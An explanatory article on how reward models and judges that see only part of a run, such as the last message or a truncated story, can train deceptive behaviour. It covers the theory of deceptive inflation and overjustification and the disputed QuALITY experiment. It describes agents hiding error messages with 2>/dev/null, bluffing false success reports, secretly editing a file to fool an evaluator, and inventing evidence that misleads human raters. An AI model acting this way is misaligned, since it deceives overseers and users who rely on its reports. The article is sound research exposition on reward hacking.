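# Reward models that see only the last message or part of the context, and the behaviour they train

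## What a grader is shown and what can be missing

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants and AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, a grader scores it, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a person, a reward model, or a judge. A reward model is a second model that has learned from human or AI preferences to give any text a numerical score. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with scoring instructions.

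The grader often sees only part of what happened. A document may exceed a length limit, code may pass along only the latest message, or an agent may work for an hour and hand over one paragraph. The grader's view is the part of the task, conversation or run that reaches the grader. Several research groups have studied what policies learn under such graders, including whether they learn to write confident summaries of work they did not do. The evidence includes a mathematical theory and some training experiments, one of them disputed, but much of it comes from observing finished models whose training nobody outside the developer can inspect.

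### How a score trains a policy

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the standard RLHF recipe into three steps. In the first two, developers teach a model to follow instructions and then collect preference data to train a reward model. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those choices. It usually does this by giving answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), with the probability that a person prefers A equal to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Lambert warns that people only judged the winning answer better than the alternatives they saw, and every answer they saw may have been wrong.

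In the third step, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates how much better or worse each answer scored than expected. It then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse ones less probable. To keep one batch of scores from damaging the model, PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its old value. A further penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point.

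An LLM judge can replace the reward model. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt that asks for an impartial comparison of two assistants' answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and other qualities. Below the instructions, the template has room for only one user question and two answers, so the judge has to assess accuracy from what it already knows.

Any grader's score is a proxy reward, a substitute measure of how good the answer is. If there is an independent answer key, researchers can compare the proxy with ground-truth accuracy, the share of answers that are correct according to the key. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not improve.

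### Same view, same score

Two runs that look the same in the grader's view get the same score, so training does not distinguish between them. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the full record of one run (messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer), and let v(τ) be the grader's view of it. Training uses the score r(v(τ)), so if v(τ₁) = v(τ₂), the two scores are equal, however different τ₁ and τ₂ are. A judge that samples its verdicts may score the same view slightly differently each time, but the difference contains no information about the hidden part.

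Suppose a coding agent is told to fix a bug and run the tests, and the grader sees only the final message. In run 1, the agent fixes the bug, runs the tests and reports that they pass. In run 2, it edits the code, never runs the tests, and writes the same message. In runs 3 and 4, it runs the tests, sees two failures and reports them. The grader gives runs 1 and 2 a score of 0.9 each, and runs 3 and 4 a score of 0.2 each. REINFORCE Leave One Out, a simple algorithm that Lambert describes, subtracts the average of the other three scores from each run's score. Runs 1 and 2 each get 0.9 − 0.43 = +0.47, and runs 3 and 4 each get −0.47.

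The false report in run 2 therefore gets the same reinforcement as the true one in run 1. If skipping the tests is easier to learn, the policy will sample it more often and the reinforcement will add up. Run 2 may also have left the same two tests failing as runs 3 and 4, but its false report scores higher than their candid ones, so the update makes run 2's behaviour more likely and candid reports less likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a theory around this second effect, which they call deceptive inflation.

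In practice, what the grader sees is rarely identical across runs, and a careful grader might notice that run 2's message quotes no test output. But the policy also writes that message, and nothing prevents it from learning to write one that looks better supported.

### Four kinds of missing context

What goes missing may be the source text, the earlier turns of a conversation, the agent's actions and their results, or the later outcome.

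A grader may not be shown the source text that an answer is about. For example, a policy reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice, while the grader gets the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The grader can then judge whether the argument is coherent, but not whether its quotations are real. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that they found this arrangement in the code of a published experiment on a reading test called QuALITY, where the scoring functions never passed the story on. In other cases, the software cuts the text at a fixed number of tokens to fit a limit, and the decisive paragraph comes after the cut. Longer inputs also cost money. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment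 with room for the full stories, each run used roughly eight A100 graphics processors for about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

Earlier turns can also be missing from what the grader sees. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in her first message and asks for a dessert recipe in her fifth. A grader that receives only the fifth message and the reply may give full marks to a recipe for almond cake. The usual way of collecting preference data makes this mistake easy, though it does not require it. As Lambert explains, people normally give one preference per conversation, on the reply to the final prompt. They can see the whole conversation, so their verdict on the last reply can take account of everything before it. The grader loses that context if the code that assembles its input includes only the last exchange, as it would if someone put a long chat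 into a template with one slot for the question.

People who grade an agent usually don't see the work behind its answer. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT browsing the web. Users never see the pages the model read, yet they can click thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. A user who likes a summary doesn't know whether the page supported it. Cost and patience also limit what graders read, since a person can read a final report in a minute but may need an afternoon for the log behind it. Lang and colleagues expect partial views to become the default for human evaluators as tasks grow more complex.

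The later outcome differs from the other three because it may not exist yet at grading time. For example, a user might rate a model's investment advice the same evening, when it will take a year to learn whether the advice was good. A longer input would not help the grader here. The grader could wait, use a forecast, or accept the model's own account of how things are going, but relying on the model's account is risky. Lang and colleagues imagine a system that manages someone's assets and tells the owner that the assets are growing when they are shrinking. They leave this case out of their mathematics, where they assume that what the evaluator observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent chooses to report.

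Context is sometimes left out on purpose. A developer may score only the final answer so that the score puts less pressure on the reasoning that led to it. The designers of a test may also replace a long record with the one fact that matters. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) did this to check whether coding agents had reviewed the files they said they had. A program worked out from the transcript which files' contents had reached the agent, and the judge received that list and the agent's final report, but not the transcript. This was an evaluation of finished models, and no policy trained on the scores, but it shows that a short input can be enough if it contains the evidence needed to settle the question.

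Context can also be missing before policy training starts, when people compare answers to produce the reward model's training data. If they did not see the source text, the reward model learned to predict choices made without it. Giving the reward model the full document later would not obviously fix this, since nothing in its training taught it to check answers against the document.

### What the grader sees and how often it scores

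How much a grader sees is separate from how many scores it gives, though writing on agents often confuses the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a reward function may evaluate the final answer, the intermediate steps, or both. A grader that gives one score per run may still have read every step, although that distinction makes it easy to assume it read only the final answer. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests reward models that assess agents operating a computer. The reward model uses the user's instruction and the full sequence of screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasons to judge whether the run succeeded, and it also judges each step.

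*Guided by Trajectories* (2026) trains models that use tools while reasoning, and gives each run up to two scores. The first is an outcome reward that measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the answer key. If that reward is positive, a separate reward model adds one score for the quality of the reasoning process as a whole. The outcome reward depends only on overlap with the key, so persuasive wording doesn't raise it. But it can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer, which is presumably why the recipe includes the second score. *All-in-One Memory* (2026), which trains agents to manage a long-term memory, scores every step, and the grader's input includes the full trajectory, the correct answer and the passages that support it.

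A reward model can score every token and still be trained on little information about each answer. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict after every token whether an answer will turn out correct. In training, every token in an answer gets the same label, based only on whether the final result was right. If the result is correct, the labels don't reflect any errors in the reasoning.

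The two problems also cause different harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, calls a single outcome score spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse" of agent training. The difficulty it identifies is that the policy has to learn from that one score which of many steps helped. This makes learning slow and noisy, but it does not by itself reward a false report. That happens only when the grader cannot check the report.

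### What the grader lacks and what the policy lacks

The answer to a question about a contract might depend on clause 14. If the policy has the clause and the grader does not, the policy could answer correctly, but a correct answer earns no more than an equally well-argued wrong one. If the grader has the clause and the policy does not, the policy can only guess. The grader will catch the wrong guesses, and it could reward the policy for admitting that the text it was given does not settle the question. If neither has the clause, the policy cannot learn to answer correctly and the grader cannot detect wrong answers, so training can improve little except how convincing the answers sound.

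Lang and colleagues study the first case in isolation, with a policy that sees the full state of the world and an evaluator that sees only observations. The QuALITY experiment had both gaps, because its code also cut most of the story from the policy's input. What to call the resulting behaviour depends on what the policy saw. A policy that invents a quotation because it never had the page is bluffing, while one that misreports a page it had is contradicting information it was given. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, and they made sure that the files in each task fitted into every model's input.

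### Two questions for every case

To test directly whether the missing context causes the misleading behaviour, researchers would need to train the same policy twice, with and without the context in the grader's view, and compare the results. Few studies do this. A false claim from a finished model shows that the behaviour exists, but not what the grader saw during training, which companies rarely publish. False claims might equally result from the pretraining text, or from a grader that had all the evidence and read it carelessly.

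The other question is whether an ordinary training pipeline would have the same gap. If it would not, the gap is a confound, a feature of the experiment's set-up that could produce the reported effect by itself. The two sides of the QuALITY dispute disagree about this. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic imitation of human evaluation, while the critics hold that a production team would treat the same omissions as major bugs. Both views are plausible, since hurried raters do skip long documents, and a team that trains a model to answer questions about stories would presumably notice that its reward model had never received a story.

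## An agent that hides its error messages: the theory of evaluators who see only part of a run

Lang and colleagues mathematically compare the policy that is best for a person with the policy that looks best to her when she sees only part of each run. They assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that reproduces her judgements exactly, and training that finds the policy with the highest score. Any remaining harm therefore comes from what she cannot see and what she assumes about it.

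### The shell example

Their main example is an agent that types commands into a terminal to install Nvidia graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on a graphics card. The output of each command goes into a log, and the evaluator reads only the log.

Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, or it can try to install CUDA in one of two ways. The ordinary command logs either a success or an error. The other adds `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages. A successful installation still leaves its confirmation in the log, but a failed one leaves nothing.

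Lang and colleagues assign 1 point to working drivers and another 10 to working CUDA. They subtract 5 points for a failed CUDA installation and a further r for hiding the failure, because the evaluator would rather know about it. If the log contains nothing after the driver confirmation, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. The evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability p_H, so she values such a log at the average of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

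| What happened after the drivers | What the log contains about CUDA | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | nothing | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | nothing | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error logged | an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | a confirmation | 11 | 11 |

Suppose r = 1 and the evaluator considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely. She then values a silent log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. A failure with a visible error is worth −4 and a hidden failure is worth −5, but she rates the hidden failure two points higher than the visible one.

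If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the ordinary command has a true average return of 3.5, the error-hiding command 3, and stopping 1. An evaluator who sees only the log would score them 3.5, 4.5 and −2 on average, so training favours hiding the errors. The agent only has to try the trick a few times during training and get better scores when it does; it doesn't need to understand why this works.

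The agent benefits from hiding errors as long as a silent log looks better to the evaluator than a visible error, which is true whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the agent does better by logging its errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Her uncertainty about a silent log is not enough to protect her, because a visible error makes her certain that something failed.

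### What training maximises and what the person wants

Let G(τ) be the true return of a run τ, meaning how good the whole run was for the person. The true objective J(π) is the average of G over the runs a policy π can produce, weighted by their probabilities.

The evaluator sees only v(τ), her view of the run. Let B(τ′ | v(τ)) be the probability she gives to the run having really been τ′. The return she expects is

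G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | v(τ)) · G(τ′),

where the sum covers all possible runs τ′. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the runs that π produces, so it measures how good the policy looks to her.

When she compares two runs, she chooses the first with probability σ(β × the difference in expected return), where σ is the same function that reward models use and β is a positive number that measures how consistent her choices are. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw both runs in full. If she had, her choices would reveal G up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. When she sees only logs, the same calculation yields G_obs, and training maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove this for deterministic views, in which each run always produces the same log.

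They then measure the evaluator's errors in each direction. The overestimation error of a run is E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)). Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of a policy π. In the shell example with the numbers above, the evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points. Hidden failures make up half the runs, so the error-hiding policy has an Ē⁺ of 1.5.

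Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy, for which they take the truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower J. The evaluator underestimates it less, but it does worse work.

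Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave household examples of both to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He might also take a detour through the living room with the broom so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because the detour takes longer and interrupts their television.

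Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or to model what the person believes. Emmons said they deliberately left out the agent's internal processes so that behaviour learned by trial and error could count as deception. This makes the definitions easy to apply to trained systems, but it means finding deceptive inflation does not show that a model is scheming.

### When the evaluator is suspicious

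A more suspicious evaluator can stop the agent from hiding errors and still get a bad result. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, she values that policy at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA averages −2.5, which looks better to her, so training selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

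The evaluator no longer overestimates anything, and her underestimation error falls from 5.4 to zero. But achieving this lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification.

In this case, training cannot choose the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is of a silent log. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log. An agent that tries CUDA and discards the errors leaves the same log when the installation fails, but an impressive confirmation when it succeeds. The error-hiding policy therefore scores higher than stopping if the installation has any chance of success.

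Lang and colleagues' other example shows the effect of too much trust. An agent installs Python and can then choose to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, with a command that logs errors but is silent on success. Adding a `--verbose` flag produces a long confirmation that the person doesn't want to read. Suppose the installation works half the time and the long log reduces her payoff by 1 point. The agent produces the long log if she thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success, but above 30% it doesn't try to install NumPy, because silence already earns part of the credit for a success and an attempt could produce a visible error.

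It is less clear how much people should worry about overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves the advisor well informed but no time to plan the next step. Filan objected that someone who worries about what an AI is doing might be glad if it worked hard to keep her informed. Emmons agreed that overjustification was not a new danger and described it as a tax on caution. He was also hopeful because the pressure to look good gives the agent a reason to show good work that the person would otherwise miss.

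### Why at least one of the two must appear

The central theorem compares π*, a policy that maximises the true objective J, with π_obs, a policy that maximises J_obs. If the view is deterministic and neither policy maximises the other's objective, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that every difference between how a run looks and how good it is must be either an overestimate or an underestimate. Averaged over a policy's runs, this gives

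Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, the gap J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs than for π*. Substituting the errors for the gap and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the overestimation bracket is positive, π_obs has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than π*, which is deceptive inflation. If the underestimation bracket is positive, π_obs has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than π*, which is overjustification.

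The argument relies on very little about RLHF, requiring only that one policy looks better than another but is worse. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Emmons thought the trade-off would arise in any process that maximises how good a person believes the result to be, but he wanted to check the mathematics before claiming so.

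The theorem's generality also limits its use to a developer. It doesn't show that a partial view always does harm, because π_obs may also be optimal for J. In the original shell example, this happens when the evaluator's suspicion is above 83%. A mistaken evaluator doesn't always lead to a bad policy either. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which training selects the best policy even though the evaluator overrates it, and others in which it selects a poor policy even though she underrates it.

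Filan raised a difficulty with the definition of deceptive inflation. If the truly optimal policy happens to teach the person many things that are hard to explain, a policy that explains less could count as deceptive. Emmons replied that he and his co-authors had considered letting users choose a different reference policy, but decided that the choice changed the definition's meaning so much that people could easily misuse it.

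Even an evaluator who knows about these problems can't always vote in a way that avoids them, as a small counterexample from Lang and colleagues shows. An agent chooses between actions a, b and c. Action c is the best choice, although it occasionally ends in the same outcome as a, and the evaluator can't distinguish the usual result of c from the result of b. However she votes, the learned reward must give those two results the same score, so the agent never has a reason to pick c. If that score is higher than the score for a's outcome, the agent picks b, because c sometimes ends in the lower-scoring outcome. If it is lower, the agent picks a.

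### Recovering the true return

Part of the problem is that the training system wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. Emmons illustrated this with a broken screen that swaps red and blue. If the system doesn't account for the fault, it infers that a person who likes red likes blue, but if it does, it can reverse her answers. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return a system could recover in general if it had an exact model of what the evaluator believed after seeing each log.

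They answer that her choices determine G up to an added constant and a set of functions they call the ambiguity. Let B be the table of her beliefs, with one row for each log and one column for each run. Another return function, G + G′, leads to the same choices if G′ averages to zero under every row of B and can be produced by adding up rewards for the individual states in a run. In notation, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns state rewards into returns. If only G′ = 0 qualifies, her choices are enough to identify the best policy.

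The shell example stays ambiguous even under this ideal condition. When CUDA installs correctly, the log is the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so we can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If she considers them equally likely, a return function that adds 100 points to a success with `2>/dev/null` and subtracts 100 points from a success without it would explain her choices as well as the true one. An agent trained on this function would discard its errors every time.

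The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Silence after the Python confirmation is the only log with two possible explanations. Every other log has a single cause, and a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its states, so the system can use those logs to calculate the value of installing Python and then stopping. If the evaluator values silence at 2.5 points more than that, and the system has her estimate that a quiet success was 50% likely, it can calculate that a quiet success is worth 5 points more than stopping.

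Lang and colleagues tested both examples on simulated evaluators, with two settings for each. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. Modelling beliefs can even lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would find, as happens in one of their constructed cases with some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices.

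A real system would also have to know the table B. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the recovered return. But nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of machine states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) accepts this criticism of the earlier work and proposes a simpler model. The model assumes that people think in features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", and that the return is the sum over all features of each feature's strength times how much the person values it. The person's belief after an observation is then a list of how strongly she thinks each feature was present.

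A well-known case from 2017 illustrates the idea. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. If the training system had access to their beliefs, it could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

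In this model the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, across all the observations she might see, are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. Nobody has a list of a person's features, but they show that a different belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and flexible enough to represent everything the true one can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

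### An evaluator who learns from experience

So far, the evaluator's beliefs have not depended on the agent's behaviour. A real evaluator might notice that confident reports often turn out to be false and trust them less. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J if she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, though they consider this assumption unrealistic. Her guesses about individual runs could still be wrong, but the errors would cancel out on average. Filan pointed out that the assumption is hard to satisfy even approximately, because the evaluator's beliefs have to match the behaviour that those beliefs produce. If she expects deception, she gets an agent that overjustifies, and if she expects honesty, she gets one that deceives.

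Individual reports can still be dishonest when beliefs are correct on average. The following example is invented, not taken from Lang and colleagues. An agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always knows whether it has succeeded. The grader sees only the final message. It scores a confident report of success by the probability that the report is true, and scores an admitted failure 0. The agent reports every success, and in a share b of its failures it bluffs by sending the same confident report.

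The agent now ends a share 0.6 + 0.4b of its runs with a confident report. If the grader still trusts these reports completely and gives each a reward of 1, the mean reward rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4b, although the agent completes no more tasks than before. If the grader recalibrates, it gives each confident report a reward of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4b), the share of such reports that are true.

| Share of failures bluffed (b) | Mean reward, trusting grader | Pay per confident report, recalibrated grader | Mean reward, recalibrated grader |
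|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Recalibration brings the mean back to 0.6, but the agent still has a reason to bluff. After any failure, a confident report scores between 0.6 and 1, and an admission scores 0. Suppose b is 0.5 and the agent does 100 tasks. It sends 60 true reports, 20 bluffs and 20 admissions. Every confident report, true or false, scores 0.15 above the mean, and every admission scores 0.6 below it. Training therefore makes bluffs more likely and admissions less likely until b reaches 1.

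At that point, the agent reports success every time and the grader gives every run a reward of 0.6. The grader is perfectly calibrated, but only because 0.6 matches the agent's overall success rate. The messages no longer help it distinguish successful runs from failed ones. A developer who watched only the mean reward would see no change. Each false report of success slightly lowers the reward for all later confident reports, but not for the run that contained it.

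Whether the agent has become worse depends on what the person wants. If she cares only about how many tasks it completes (r = 0 in the shell example), nothing has changed for her. If a false report harms her, for example by leading her to ship broken code, the bluffing agent is worse than the honest one.

An evaluator who recalibrates does better in the original shell example. Once the agent hides every failed CUDA installation, silence after the driver confirmation always means a hidden failure. If she learns this, she values silence at −4 − r, below the −4 for a visible error, so hiding no longer benefits the agent. She can punish silence without punishing success because a successful installation leaves a confirmation that a failed one can't produce. By contrast, the bluffing agent's true and false reports are identical, so lowering the score of one also lowers the other. To change the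 incentive, the developer would have to give the grader evidence that distinguishes them, or reward honest admissions.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Lang and colleagues' theorem does not set a minimum size for the harm. In the shell example, hiding errors lowers the person's true return by half a point and the unnecessary installation attempt lowers it by 3.5 points, but both figures follow from payoffs that Lang and colleagues chose. If r were 0.01 instead of 1, hiding errors would barely lower the true return but would still count as deceptive inflation.

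The theory also describes the best-scoring policy without showing that training would find it. Lang and colleagues fitted a reward function to a simulated evaluator's choices between 28 pairs of runs, then used value iteration, which calculates the optimal policy exactly. The results matched the predicted thresholds in every case in the shell example and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. This confirms that reward learning from partial views leads to the wrong objective, but it doesn't test whether a language model would discover that hiding errors is rewarded. An algorithm such as PPO learns only from runs that the policy produces, so an agent that never tries discarding its errors will never receive the reward for it. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy may make the agent even less likely to learn this behaviour.

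Real evaluators are also less orderly than the ones in the theory, and learned reward models add biases of their own. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with these complications, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not analysed how training would arrive at the optimal policy, and that experiments were still needed to find out how often these failures occur in practice.

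There is some evidence that training can produce this behaviour. The simulated robot hand learned from real people who misread what they saw. Lang and Forré also cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, by Denison and colleagues, a language model secretly altered a file so that the simulated evaluator believed it had completed a checklist. These cases show that agents can exploit a gap in what the evaluator sees, but not how often this happens when companies train their models.

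## A reading test whose reward model never saw the story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a language model to mislead real people. They trained models to answer reading questions and to write programs. After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct about as often as before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that the reading result came from missing context, not from RLHF as companies practise it. Their re-run supports part of that argument and weakens another.

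### The experiment as published

The reading test, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about passages, including short stories and articles, that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The programming benchmark, APPS, has algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

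They trained the reading policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in two separate set-ups. In one, a task-specific reward model imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for their study of AI debate, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In the other, a general reward model learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

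The programming task needed no reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at r = 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

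In the final comparison, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The reading evaluators could see the whole passage, and the programming evaluators could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

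| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

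These figures also give a rough estimate of how the change in approval was split between wrong and correct outputs. If correctness stayed the same, adding the changes in wrong and correct outputs accepted gives the change in approval, and subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the error rate. With the general reward model, accepted wrong outputs rose by 8.4 percentage points as a share of all outputs, and accepted correct ones rose by 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, accepted wrong outputs rose by 10.8 points and accepted correct ones fell by 4.8. In programming, accepted wrong outputs rose by about 14 points and accepted correct ones did not increase. A model that had only learned to write better would presumably have gained approval for its correct outputs too.

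Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. They weren't trying less hard either. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programming evaluators wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

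Wen and colleagues called this behaviour U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". They argued that earlier researchers had induced misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by prompting a model to deceive or by designing a reward for it to exploit, whereas U-Sophistry emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. The detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

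As a check, they also trained policies directly against the answer key and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled people much less. They took this as evidence that the imperfect reward had caused the effect and that their RLHF code worked.

For the reading task, this check can't reveal a fault in what the reward model receives, because a run scored by the answer key doesn't use the reward model. Such a run also doesn't reward the policy for arguing well. The explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure", so the run removed the pressure to persuade along with the errors in the reward.

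### What the code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment, and they began by reproducing the reading result with the general reward model. As in the original, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy in the original was about 52% before training and 50% after, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

They then noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published checkpoint from before RLHF already answered B in 88.5% of cases, so the policy was hardly using the text to choose its answers even before RLHF strengthened this habit.

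They suspected that a length limit was the cause. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it was not in about 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full story, but its verdicts on the shortened stories are still only a model's estimates, and the prompt set a strict standard by asking whether the answer followed unambiguously.

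If the estimate is right, the policy had little room to improve. With 12–14% of questions answerable, answering all of those correctly and guessing on the rest would give a score of 56–57%, only four or five points above where the policy started. It could do better only by picking up hints from the story's opening or the wording of the options. Under this limit, it is much less surprising that RLHF did not improve accuracy.

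The reward models had even less information. Neither received any part of the story, so the policy lost no reward by inventing quotations. These are good conditions for deceptive inflation, but they make it hard to draw conclusions about graders who can check quotations against the story.

The critics complain that the paper mentions neither omission. A table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader therefore could not tell from the table that the reward model never saw the story.

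### The re-run with full stories

For their own version, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because they needed a model that could read longer texts. They also prompted the policy to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), whereas the original policy answered first and then justified its answer. They based the reward model's prompt on the instructions that Khan and colleagues had given their judges.

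Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the proxy reward rose with it, and the policy no longer favoured one letter so heavily. Some of the improvement may have come from the policy learning to finish its answers. Accuracy recorded during training started at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and early in training the policy often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. But finishing every answer and still guessing would only bring accuracy to 50%, so most of the rise above that level must have come from choosing better answers.

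The new model or the new prompts might have been responsible for this. To check, the critics kept both but again gave the reward model no story and the policy only a shortened one. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking, which they defined here as proxy reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

| | Story missing for the reward model and cut for the policy | Full story for both |
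|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before argument | proxy reward up, accuracy about 52% → 50% | no run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | accuracy near 50%, no reward hacking by the critics' definition | proxy reward up, accuracy 49% → 72% |

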